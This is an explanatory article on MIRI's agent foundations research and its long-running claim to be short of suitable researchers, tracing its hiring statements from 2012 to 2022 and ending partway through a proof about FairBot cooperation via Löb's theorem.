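# MIRI's hiring bar and the claimed shortage of researchers suited to agent foundations

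## What is MIRI, what is agent foundations, and what does "talent-constrained" mean?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the danger that future AI systems could escape human control and cause human extinction. In 2013 it turned to mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making a powerful AI system pursue the aims people intend. For about a decade, MIRI's leaders said that a lack of suitable people held this research back more than a lack of money did. If so, one more suitable mathematician would have helped a great deal and an extra donation rather little. But if they were wrong, MIRI may have turned away people who could have done the work.

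### MIRI in outline

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It became MIRI in early 2013, and *2013 in Review* dates its turn to technical research to the same months. MIRI (2024) says it spent the years from about 2006 to 2012 building communities around existential risk and clear thinking. MIRI (2013) explained the turn to research in a strategy post in April 2013. The institute had been running research, rationality training and a conference called the Singularity Summit. The training went to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and Singularity University acquired the Summit. MIRI kept the research, put less effort into public outreach and placed a new emphasis on "Friendly AI", the older name for AI that reliably benefits people.

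In December 2014 MIRI published a research agenda, which it announced along with six supporting papers in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). It named the agenda "Agent Foundations" only in 2016, to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. From 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into new, engineering-heavy research. In 2018 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, announced that most results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

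By January 2024, policy and public communication had become MIRI's top priority. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: the institute had grown more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) still supported some alignment research, though its own agent foundations work had ended.

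### What agent foundations research is about

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what it is to reason, decide and pursue goals. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* page describes the aim as developing the basic concepts and theory that engineers of safe AI systems would later need.

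*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) explains the agenda's ambition through chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal chess player as a search through the tree of possible moves. Nobody could build that player, since the tree is far too large, but the description gave programmers an ideal to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for intelligence in general, before anyone built a system smarter than its makers.

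Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that a reasoner has neither proved nor refuted. People and computers face it constantly, for instance whenever they guess what a long program will do. The problem is how to assign probabilities to such statements. Suppose a sealed box holds a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know which machine is inside can use ordinary probability theory to predict the chute. Someone who has the full blueprint but no time to trace the ball's path cannot, because the theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, so the blueprint already fixes the probability of each chute at 1 or 0.

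The standard fix spreads probability over all the complete and consistent ways of marking mathematical sentences true or false. No real reasoner can do this, so it has to approximate by keeping the assignments that look consistent so far and discarding each one when it finds a contradiction. It is also unclear which probability distribution to start from. Soares and Fallenstein report that Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive one, but Sawin and Demski then showed that no computation can approximate it.

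Another puzzle is how an agent should decide when others can predict it or share its reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that the players are exact copies running the same deterministic program. A player using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, sees that defecting gives one more point either way, and defects. The copy does the same, so both get 1. But the copy was always going to make the same move, so the outcomes worth 3 and 0 were never possible, and the player would have got 2 by cooperating.

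Most people see this quickly, but stating it rigorously requires a theory of what would happen if a deterministic program did something it does not in fact do. In 2014 there was no satisfactory theory of this kind. It is also unclear what counts as a copy, since the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or match the player's choice only 98% of the time.

The agenda also covers trust between an agent and its successor. Suppose an AI system can write an improved version of itself and must decide whether to switch it on. It cannot check in advance what the new version would do in every situation, because if it could, the new version would be no smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning as a whole. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot justify this trust by arguing that its own reasoning is sound and the successor reasons the same way. By Gödel's second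 incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the agent cannot prove that a successor using the same rules is sound. It can do this for a successor with weaker rules, but weaker rules are a poor fit for a successor that is meant to be smarter.

Soares writes in *A Guide to MIRI's Research* that work of this kind looks much more like pure mathematics than software engineering. MIRI calls the goal "deconfusion", which means getting to the point where people can think about a topic without talking nonsense. Soares compares this to progress on infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse an ordinary student today. His favourite example from MIRI is logical induction, a later answer to the question about unproved statements. It pleased him because a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could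 write down any theory of the matter. He did not expect machine learning researchers to use it.

This complicates hiring. An engineer can test a program by running it, but Soares conceded in 2018 that people had to recognise MIRI's progress mostly through abstract arguments, with weak support from demonstrations. He guessed that most outsiders would see no practical interest in it. Somebody therefore has to judge which questions are worth asking and which results count as progress. This judgement is called research taste, and at MIRI a few people exercised it.

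### Short of people or short of money

Talk of "talent gaps" comes largely from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice within the movement, popularised the term in 2015 with *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*.

*Talent vs. funding constraints*, a post on the EA Forum, illustrates the distinction with two organisations that have ten staff each and want to grow. Organisation A has $5 million a year and has been trying to hire for a year, but has found nobody suitable. Organisation B has good applicants but can't afford to hire them, because its budget of under $1 million barely covers its present costs. If one more researcher costs, say, $100,000 a year, giving A that amount would only add to its unspent money, whereas finding it one more suitable person would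 add a year of research. B could use the same $100,000 to hire someone who has already applied, but without more money it couldn't hire another suitable applicant.

An organisation is talent-constrained if it would gain more from one more suitable person than from the money that person would cost. It is funding-constrained if it knows of suitable people or projects but lacks the money to pay for them. Both are matters of degree, and 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* points out that they are not opposites. A charity can be short of both people and money if its plan needs many expensive specialists who are hard to identify. Several organisations in a 2018 survey reported being short of neither; in such cases the limit may be managers' time or the lack of a good plan.

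Vipul Naik (2014), in *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations*, proposed a stricter test: a talent-constrained organisation would rather have one outstanding hire than enough money to hire several people at its current salaries. In the example above, A would refuse a gift of $300,000 to get the right researcher. Naik then asked why A does not simply offer the researcher $300,000.

### At what wage, where, for what work, by whose standard

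Labour economists have been asking Naik's question for decades. *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?* (Veneri, 1999), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics article, describes a shortage as employers wanting more workers than are qualified, available and willing to work at the prevailing wage. Most shortages should fade if pay is free to rise, but some last for years because training is slow or demand keeps growing faster than supply.

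Employers' complaints are a poor guide to which is which. Veneri checked 68 occupations in the American boom of 1992–97 for fast job growth, fast pay growth and low unemployment. Seven showed all three, but only special education teachers were clearly scarce, and she found little or no other evidence of a tight market for the other six. No such statistics exist for agent foundations researchers, so the evidence on MIRI is mostly what people said, plus a few counts and accounts.

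*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* counts an organisation as talent-constrained only if it lacks the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". By that standard, a charity that pays far below the market doesn't count until it has tried paying more. But paying more can cost much more than the new hire's salary. Suppose an organisation has ten staff on $100,000 each, and an eleventh will come only for $110,000. If fairness requires the same raise for everybody, the hire costs $210,000, made up of $110,000 in salary and $100,000 in raises. 80,000 Hours use this arithmetic to explain why organisations do not always offer more. It shows that a suitable person may exist but be too expensive to hire.

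Location also limits the supply of researchers. In 2018 Soares told applicants that they had to be physically in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting. This excluded people who had the ability but couldn't move, for example because their family lived elsewhere.

The number of people who can help MIRI also depends on what work it wants done. In the same announcement, MIRI wrote that until it began its new engineering-heavy research, it had known how to speed up its work only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, and that it could now use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Nobody had trained those engineers in the meantime. More people could help because MIRI had changed the work.

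The standard is the hardest of these to see from outside. Veneri notes that employers grow used to a particular calibre of candidate, and when the market tightens they may report a shortage because the available candidates do not match their notion of "ideal". The shortage is real to the employer, but an economist may doubt it because a qualified person would have filled the job. MIRI's standard included research taste as well as skill. Soares wrote that the institute had once required an "extremely close fit" on taste, and that it could now relax this somewhat.

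### Scarcity and taste

MIRI's trouble finding people could be explained in two ways. The scarcity account is that very few people anywhere combined the mathematical ability, philosophical sense and interest in the problem that agent foundations demands, so any competent employer would have found almost no one. The taste account is that the bar measured agreement with a small group's view of good research, so capable people who would have approached the problem differently fell below it.

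If suitable researchers are scarce, wide searches and better pay should bring in few good people, and few of those MIRI rejected should go on to do strong work of this kind elsewhere. If MIRI is instead selecting for its own research taste, some of the people it rejected should do well at other employers, and its offers should depend at least as much on agreement about research as on ability.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2014, gave evidence in a comment under Naik's post both that suitable people were scarce and that MIRI had trouble recognizing them. He claimed a "genuine absence of talented people" in MIRI's case, and reasoned sensibly that the world does not train people for this work as it trains programmers or financiers. Yet he ranked that explanation third, behind the harm that unequal pay does to morale and the reluctance of managers and donors to pay high salaries. Yudkowsky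 had just ranked it third too. Muehlhauser also mentioned that Soares, a hire he was glad of, had no research publications and had learned logic and model theory only a few months before joining. He wrote that there were probably other good hires out there, but he did not know what they looked like. An employer in that position will turn away some people who would have done the work well, and will find it hard to tell these mistakes from a real shortage.

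Selecting for taste can have a purpose other than vanity. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* argues that an organisation with unconventional views cannot rely on common sense to keep a new colleague aligned with them, so it may have to turn away people who look suitable on paper.

Both explanations can be partly true, because each filter shrinks the pool left by the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in the world have the ability, one in ten of them cares about the problem, and one in ten of those shares MIRI's taste. That leaves 100 people with the ability and interest, 10 of whom share MIRI's taste. MIRI would be right to say that hiring is very hard. Whether it was also making a mistake by excluding the other 90 depends on the work they would have done.

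## What did MIRI say about its shortage of researchers, from 2012 to 2022?

MIRI's leaders mostly mentioned the shortage in passing, in appeals to donors, yearly reviews and answers to questions on internet forums. Over ten years they asked first for young mathematicians, then for engineers as well, and finally for people who could come up with a new approach or run a project alone. Their statements about money changed faster, sometimes within a few months.

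### Young mathematicians, 2012–2014

In June 2012, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, Luke Muehlhauser was writing a series of posts called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction". In one of them, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), he wrote that much of the work on Friendly AI required inventing new mathematics, so the institute was looking for young people gifted in mathematics and computer science. He thought young people were more open to radical ideas such as AI risk, had not yet settled into careers and competition for status, and were better at inventing mathematics because the mind declines with age.

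Readers questioned the point about age. One asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, a celebrated mathematical physicist then aged 60, if he offered to work on Friendly AI. The answer was that the institute was targeting young people but was not closed to older ones. Another reader cited a 1988 review of research on age and achievement, in which mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the peak, while the average quality of a contribution did not seem to change. The same reader then recalled once citing contrary studies, in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive.

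Most of Muehlhauser's post lists things that money could buy. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction by Yudkowsky, was already one of the institute's best recruiting tools, because a surprising number of people in mathematics and computer science departments read it. The institute planned to print the first chapters cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out at leading departments. It also planned to run SPARC, a summer program on rationality for mathematically exceptional high-school students, for roughly $30,000.

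Other ideas had to wait for more funding. The institute wanted to sponsor events such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to build a network of mathematically able people who would talk to promising recruits one after another. It also wanted to write up its open problems, so that people who didn't care about AI risk might still find one they liked working on. Muehlhauser was describing a shortage of people that donations would ease, which is different from saying that an extra donation would do little good.

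At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher. In MIRI's review of that year's research, published on 18 February 2014, Muehlhauser wrote that operations talent, including executives, was easier to find than talent for Friendly AI research. He concluded that MIRI should hire enough operations staff to keep grant proposals, event planning and bibliographies away from the researchers, even if four operations staff to one researcher looked odd for a research institute. His comparison doesn't show whether a lack of money or a lack of people limited the research more.

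Muehlhauser had also come to want older, or at least more experienced, recruits. Nearly everyone at MIRI's 2013 workshops was under 30 and had published little. He thought experienced researchers would know more of the related results, have better research habits and find it easier to write for peer review. Immigration rules also limited whom MIRI could hire. In December 2013 he reported that MIRI had won an exemption from the annual cap on American H-1B visas for skilled workers, which he expected to greatly expand the pool of possible hires. MIRI expected to hire two workshop participants in the first half of 2014, one of whom was still waiting for a visa.

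Later in 2014, Muehlhauser wrote of a "genuine absence of talented people". MIRI acted as if it believed this. Soares recalled in 2015 that donors sometimes rang to ask who in AI alignment most needed money, and that in 2014 MIRI sent several of them to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which had a much larger funding gap. Charities don't often send donors elsewhere, so this is stronger evidence than anything MIRI's staff wrote. It shows that MIRI had enough money for its plans at the time, but not whether a more ambitious plan with more recruiting would have found more people.

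### Soares on people and money, 2015

Soares took over from Muehlhauser as executive director at the start of June 2015, and on 11 June he answered questions on the EA Forum. When someone asked whether MIRI was limited more by a lack of new recruits or a lack of money to pay them, Soares replied, "Right now we're talent-constrained", but he thought MIRI was well placed to solve the problem within six months. The research team had three members. Jessica Taylor would join in August, another researcher or two were well along in the hiring process, and MIRI would run four or five more workshops and a fellows program that summer. He expected MIRI to be short of money again if it hired a handful of researchers by the end of the year.

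The balance between people and money was delicate because MIRI was very small. A handful of hires would have doubled the team, and their salaries would have quickly run down its savings. Soares was careful to say that "talent-constrained" described MIRI's situation over a few months.

Soares also explained why it was hard to grow from a team of three. The same three people were running workshops, assessing possible colleagues, attending conferences, doing research, writing it up and trying to publish it. He put growing the team first because he thought it would free up time for everything else, but recruiting took up those same people's time. MIRI was also looking for researchers who could write quickly and well, and would soon want somebody who could follow the research while spending most of the week on outreach and looking after other researchers. He said both roles needed a bit less technical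 ability than making breakthroughs.

Two months later Soares criticized the distinction between funding and talent constraints, during a dispute about "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours had asked its staff what share of altruistic graduates from good universities should aim to do this in the long term, and the median answer was 15%. Peter Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term*, suggested 50% or even 80% for the movement as a whole. Somebody from 80,000 Hours objected that Wildeford had chosen charities that could absorb a lot of money, and proposed dividing the world's problems into funding-constrained and talent-constrained ones.

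Soares, who had been recruiting for MIRI, wrote the reply of 20 August 2015, which appears in *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, the forum's page of contributions under his user name. He wrote that in his experience the talent and funding constraints were tightly intertwined, because an organisation needs money to hire talented people, often needs results to get money, and needs talented people to get results. He called the choice between the two labels incorrect and potentially harmful. As an example, he asked whether MIRI would be short of talent or short of funding if it were trying to hire a world-class researcher for $50,000 a year and couldn't find one. MIRI's salaries were higher than that by August 2015, but they had not been a year earlier, and they were still far below industry pay.

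He then said that if he could count on the money, he could address the shortage by setting up a program to look after new researchers, arranging seminars at Berkeley and Stanford, and hiring researchers mainly to recruit others. These recruiters would know the technical work well and practise getting people excited about it. These steps made sense only if MIRI could pay for them alongside the core research team and then pay the people it found. With just enough money for modest growth, he expected "a very hard time breaking the talent constraint".

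More money, he went on, would also let MIRI host visiting professors and postdocs, keep a team in close contact with the leading companies, or start a second research team with a different approach. These would create different kinds of jobs, which MIRI could fill from a wider group than the "hyper-narrow pool" it currently drew from. He conceded that MIRI then had more trouble finding first-rate mathematicians who were excited about its approach than raising money, but insisted that more money would make finding them much easier. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours soon agreed that many things are short of both money and people, and suggested thinking in terms of a spectrum.

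Soares had good reason to stress the value of donations, since MIRI was holding a fundraiser that July and August. He gave no estimate of how many researchers his seminars and recruiters would find, but his argument works without one. If nobody suitable accepts a $50,000 offer, that is evidence about the salary as well as the supply of researchers. A talent-constrained organisation can also make good use of a large gift that lasts for years, because the money would pay for a search that might find suitable researchers.

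80,000 Hours was more pessimistic about what money could do in its article on talent gaps that November. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had added $1 million, the amount it estimated the remaining high-quality proposals needed. Other rich donors wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. 80,000 Hours argued that the skills take many years to acquire and few people are interested in the research, so raising salaries would not help much.

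Soares was asking for money to reach existing logicians, which could help even if higher salaries would not produce many new ones by the following year. A seminar at Stanford, for example, might interest a logician who had never heard of MIRI. The article also mentions funders who doubted that the research was tractable and were waiting for somebody to make progress. Soares had described the same circular problem, in which funders wait for results that can't be produced without researchers.

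### What one researcher was worth

In an interview about jobs at MIRI that same autumn, Malo Bourgon, who worked on its operations, said the research team had just doubled. MIRI would not be actively looking for researchers for the next six months, but he encouraged interested people to get in touch anyway. He also said it had been very hard to find a fundraiser who was good with donors and deeply understood MIRI's problems. Because MIRI could hire only a few people, he advised applicants to have a backup plan.

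The interviewer asked how much a potential recruit would have to donate each year before MIRI would prefer the money to the person's work. Bourgon said that the researchers MIRI hires are hard to replace, and put the figure at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, depending on the person. He found it hard to imagine that anyone who could join the team and wanted to work on AI safety could do more good by earning to give.

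These are large sums for an organisation of MIRI's size. If a researcher who cost $100,000 a year left to earn money for MIRI instead, MIRI would save the salary and receive a donation of $300,000 a year on a low reading, or $1 million on a higher one. One researcher's work was therefore worth $400,000 or $1.1 million a year, between a quarter and two-thirds of MIRI's 2015 budget of about $1.65 million. That money would pay for four researchers, or for eleven. To prefer the one, MIRI must have expected that it could not find four others who would together do as much, so it was plainly talent-constrained by Naik's strict test.

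It is odd, then, that MIRI had stopped searching, because on the same figures it would lose $150,000 or $500,000 worth of work, net of salary, for each suitable person who arrived six months late. A pause makes sense if MIRI thought an active search would find nobody in those months. It also makes sense if the existing researchers' time was scarce and one more newcomer would have taken up so much of it that the team gained little. A team that has just doubled may well be in that position. *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* warns against reading too much into such valuations, because an organisation that reports being talent-constrained may still have no plans to hire many people and may keep a high bar.

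Bourgon's figure applies to people who had passed MIRI's selection, so it is weak evidence of the next-best applicant's value. Bourgon was also answering a hypothetical question, and MIRI did not have to turn down a million dollars to keep anyone.

### Short of both, 2016

MIRI (2016) invited questions on the EA Forum for 12 October 2016. A reader asked whether it had considered hiring a more senior mathematician to supervise the younger ones. So8res answered that MIRI had considered this and decided against it, because supervision did not seem to be a key bottleneck. The priority was finding people with the right intuitions in mathematics and computer science who could formalize mostly informal problems, and he had not found that these qualities correlated with seniority. He would still gladly hire senior mathematicians who wanted to do the work. Over four years, MIRI had first wanted young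 researchers, then more experienced ones, and had then come to think that seniority hardly mattered.

Soares named technical writing as one of MIRI's main bottlenecks. He also described an ideal researcher as someone who had their own view of what it would take to build an aligned AI system and chose problems based on that view, not just on what looked interesting. In 2022, MIRI said it wanted a similar kind of researcher.

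Soares had predicted that MIRI would be short of money at the end of 2015, and it was short by the end of 2016. That year's fundraiser had a basic target of $750,000 and brought in about $589,000. Later gifts made up the difference by 22 December, but Soares told donors that MIRI was "still fairly funding-constrained" and that money given in December and January would have an especially large effect on hiring plans for 2017 and 2018. Earlier that autumn, he had expected MIRI to spend slightly less than planned in 2016 because it had hired fewer new researchers than it meant to.

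MIRI was underspending because it lacked recruits, while also asking for money to pay for recruits. These facts are consistent because a salary is a commitment for several years. A small charity can have money left over this year because it hired slowly, and still worry about whether it could keep a larger team in two years. MIRI had seven technical research staff and eventually wanted between 13 and 17. It needed both more people and a bigger income to get there, and in 2016 it was sure of neither.

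### Engineers, 2018

By November 2018 donations had grown, and MIRI no longer depended on its "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician. In an announcement inviting engineers to apply, which several colleagues had helped write, Nate Soares explained that the new research involved building software to test the researchers' intuitions, then building tools to run such tests repeatedly. Hiring more programmers would allow more of this work, whereas Agent Foundations had offered them little to do. Applicants needed to be as capable as a high-end Google programmer, but they did not need a doctorate or research experience.

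Funding was no longer MIRI's main worry. Soares wrote that it was less of a bottleneck than before, "though still something of a bottleneck". MIRI now had enough money to pursue new directions alongside the old ones. It also offered to fund, or help find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment, even if the person behind it had no interest in MIRI's agenda.

In the same announcement, Soares listed the drawbacks of the new policy of keeping most research private. The first was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because outsiders would see less of its work and have fewer chances to try collaborating with it. He expected the drawbacks to be substantial and promised to work hard to offset this one. They had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and it now seemed workable partly because money was less tight. The policy may have been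 right if private research went faster, as Soares believed it did, but from then on part of MIRI's difficulty in finding researchers resulted from its own choice.

### New ideas and independent leaders, 2022

In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2015 article, saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that naming the particular skills a problem lacked was much more useful. The list it proposed instead separates "insights", meaning new ideas about how to solve a problem, from "leadership and management", which covers forming and carrying out concrete plans with existing resources. MIRI's 2022 priorities fall under those two headings.

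A member of MIRI's staff described the people it most needed in a forum comment that spring. By far the top priority was people who could generate promising new ideas about alignment, and such people seemed "empirically rare". Next came competent executives who understood unusually well what MIRI was trying to do and could run a large alignment project mostly on their own. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but each needed a leader who could see what was promising in it and develop it without constant correction from him. The staff member compared this to the difficulty of finding good founders for a company, with the further restriction that MIRI needed people who would become as attached to one of Yudkowsky's projects as most founders are to their own.

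Engineers had become a lower hiring priority. The comment advises people who fit neither description to consider Redwood Research, another alignment group, which wanted engineers much more than MIRI did. It says people with ideas should post them publicly first, and that MIRI would think it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas offered any hope, either by hiring them or by finding an outside funder.

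Someone later asked whether MIRI should hire many more second-rank researchers. The same staff member repeated these priorities and asked what such hiring would add. If MIRI already made sure everyone with a hopeful idea got funded, the remaining candidates were by definition people whose ideas it thought hopeless. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes the shortage depend heavily on who judges the ideas. "Empirically rare" refers to how seldom MIRI's staff came across ideas they found promising, and in 2022 they were deeply pessimistic about most approaches to alignment.

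This kind of shortage is harder to fix than the one Muehlhauser described ten years earlier. A bright mathematician in 2013 could work through MIRI's list of recommended textbooks, come to a workshop and start on a problem that Yudkowsky had already posed, as Soares had done. In 2022 MIRI was mainly asking for people who would bring their own approach, which no reading list can reliably teach. Preparing for one version of the job also did little to prepare someone for the next. A programmer who saw the 2018 appeal and spent three years getting ready would have found MIRI sending most engineers elsewhere.

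In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Have You Tried Hiring People?*, a reader said that MIRI did not look desperate to turn a pile of money into research. The reader noted that MIRI said on its website that it was hiring less than in recent years, and that it recommended a path to a research fellowship that seemed to mean doing a lot of MIRI-style work for free before anyone would consider an application. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher outside MIRI, replied that MIRI did have a massive pile of funding and was desperate for more useful research. Soares had asked in 2015 for money to widen a narrow pool of potential researchers. Seven years later, MIRI had the money but was recruiting less.

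## What abilities did MIRI look for, and why that mix?

### The Friendly AI team of 2012

In his June 2012 post *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser described the people the institute would need if it tried to build a safe AI itself. He wanted highly intelligent people who were especially good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level", because the team would have to invent a lot of it. The IMO is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high-school students. Team members also had to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, deeply committed to reducing AI risk and unusually rational.

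A mathematics department would not ask for most of these traits. Muehlhauser wanted them because he expected the team to work mainly on the architecture of AI systems, and that work could be dangerous if it reached people who cared less about safety. He therefore needed people who would not pass the work on or take what they knew to a job at Google or a hedge fund. They had to be altruistic because the fate of humanity might depend on them. He hoped rationality would help them avoid philosophical confusion and help the group stay together.

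He called such people "superhero mathematicians" and thought the number on Earth might be very close to zero, especially because so few were committed to reducing AI risk. He therefore planned to train people. Mathematical ability seemed the hardest thing to teach, so the institute would first find people who had it, then teach them about AI risk and rationality. It would concentrate on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined among them, and try those out for three months. His estimate of nearly zero covered only people who already met every requirement, not those who might meet them after training.

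One reader doubted that the requirements fit together. The reader argued that a very rational person would be quite unsure about morality and ready to drop AI risk if they heard better arguments, and so might not look altruistic or deeply committed. The reader also thought the plan called for one philosophical thinker, like Yudkowsky, and a team of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes.

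A young mathematician suggested relaxing the mathematical requirement instead, arguing that a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many who can understand and develop them. The institute could therefore save money by hiring more average mathematicians who met the other requirements. This would have greatly widened the pool, but such mathematicians need well-stated problems to work on, and in 2012 the institute had not yet written up its open problems.

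### The argument about the Olympiad

Another reader asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" This reader had won a medal at an international science olympiad despite handing in an incomplete first-round paper, and remembered the questions as quite easy. Two former teammates were studying medicine "to make money", so a medal didn't seem to show much altruism. The reader added that contests also miss people who never heard of them or had other things to do. Other readers said that medallists usually have a parent or teacher who spots their talent early, and that practice with standard types of problem can outweigh a good deal of talent.

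Someone from MIRI replied that the post said medal-winning *level*, and asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than the candidates so far, which were the Olympiad, the Putnam competition for undergraduates, and a perfect score at an early age on the math section of the SAT, the American college admission test. The answer was "Past achievement in original math research, of course".

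But few young people have done any research. One commenter had heard from members of graduate admissions committees that most work from high-school and undergraduate research programs is bad. Even when the work is good, an adviser has often chosen the problem and guided the student through it, so the result doesn't show whether the student could have found it alone. This was a serious drawback for MIRI because it needed people who could find problems.

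The best defence of contests came from someone who had helped select students for the SPARC summer program. This person wrote that before people began research careers in earnest, contests had far fewer false positives than almost any other outside sign of ability. Contests also missed most people of comparable ability.

That is a good argument for using contests to fill a summer camp, where the organisers want able teenagers but don't need to find all of them. It is weaker for hiring. An employer that recruits mainly through a test most suitable people never take will find few candidates even when there are many. An adult applicant may also have research that the employer can read.

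Another commenter pointed out that a recruit whose best achievement was a contest result would need five to ten more years of study before doing basic research. Someone replied that the institute could use those years to interest the person in rationality and AI risk. But contestants from 2012 would have been ready between 2017 and 2022, and by then MIRI was looking for other kinds of people.

### What a candidate had to know

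Recruits whose contest results showed talent still had a lot to learn. Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) has 22 entries with course codes: ten in mathematics, eight in computer science, and one each in statistics, electrical engineering, cognitive science and economics. The subjects include set theory, model theory, quantum computing, machine learning and the psychology of biased judgement. Helm, who helped run MIRI, thought the list and its prerequisites came to more than a bachelor's degree. A reader compared it to a double major in mathematics and computer science. Helm wrote that people who knew most of the material rarely contacted MIRI, and he urged them to do so.

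In late 2014 Soares replaced the list with his research guide, which requires much less. The basics are set theory, computability and logic, and probability theory. After that, he advises readers to choose one research topic that interests them, study it in depth and start contributing on MIRI's research forum. He explained in the LessWrong discussion *MIRI research guide* that Helm had listed whatever seemed useful or somewhat relevant, whereas Soares listed only what people needed to understand MIRI's current work. At first he left out machine learning and even the standard textbook on AI.

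This annoyed a programmer who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time and found MIRI's work, which he followed, useless to him. He argued that every real AI program simplifies the theory behind it so that a computer can run it, and that a theory of safety is worthless if the simplifications break its assumptions. Soares went back to the chess analogy. He said Shannon had not needed to know what the chess programs of his day could do, and MIRI was likewise still trying to define "friendly" behaviour, even for a machine with unlimited computing power. Another reader pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess, and that MIRI might be working from the wrong rules if it ignored the findings of practical AI research.

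Soares accepted that other approaches to safety would use existing AI techniques much more. He said it would be nice to pursue several at once, but MIRI had only three researchers. So MIRI asked for logicians to suit the approach it had chosen, and the guide isn't evidence that the alignment problem itself required them.

MIRI's March 2016 advertisement, *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference*, is narrower still. Type theory is a foundation for mathematics in which proofs can be written as programs that a computer can check. MIRI wanted somebody to build a theorem prover that could reason about theorem provers very similar to itself, beginning with a programming language that contains a full description of itself. Applicants needed experience with functional programming, preferably in Agda, Coq or Lean, which are languages for writing such proofs. Other researchers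 had recently come close, but one team's logic was too weak for MIRI's purposes and another method could not represent itself. The person hired would work mostly alone, probably for several years.

The advertisement does not ask for altruism, secrecy or a commitment to reducing AI risk. Few people can do the work it describes, but an employer can look for them in the ordinary way because they publish papers and use known software. The job is therefore quite different from a place on the team Muehlhauser described in 2012.

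### A problem that needs both logic and decision theory

A version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why MIRI wanted people who knew both subjects. The payoffs are the same as before, but the game is played only once, and each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves.

In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No defector can take advantage of such a program, but it will defect even against a copy whose code differs only by an added comment, as Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains. A program could instead run its opponent's code to predict what the opponent will do, but two programs that try this on each other never finish.

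In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study a program called FairBot, which instead looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is one, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Arithmetic is enough because a statement about what a program does can be translated into a statement about numbers.

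Suppose FairBot plays against itself, and let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, p is true exactly when p is provable. Two outcomes seem to fit this definition. Either p has a proof and both players cooperate, or it has none and both defect.

Under Löb's theorem, if a system of axioms at least as strong as arithmetic can prove "if p is provable, then p", it can also prove p. This is surprising because "if p is provable, then p" sounds harmless for any p.

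The theorem follows from Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose the system proves "if p is provable, then p", and add "not p" to it as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that the original one has no proof of p. But if the original system has no proof of p, adding "not p" cannot cause a contradiction, so the enlarged system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The original axioms therefore contradict "not p", which means they prove p.

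Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with itself. It follows from FairBot's code that if p is provable, p is true. The proof of this uses only arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem p is itself provable in arithmetic. FairBot finds that proof and cooperates, so both players get 2 points. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with showing this first.

The argument also works for two FairBots that different people wrote in different programming languages. Let a be "the first cooperates with the second" and b be "the second cooperates with the first".

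1. If a is provable, the second FairBot cooperates, so b is true. If b is provable, a is true in the same way.
2. A proof of "a and b" gives a proof of a and a proof of b.
3. So if "a and b" is provable, "a and b" is true.
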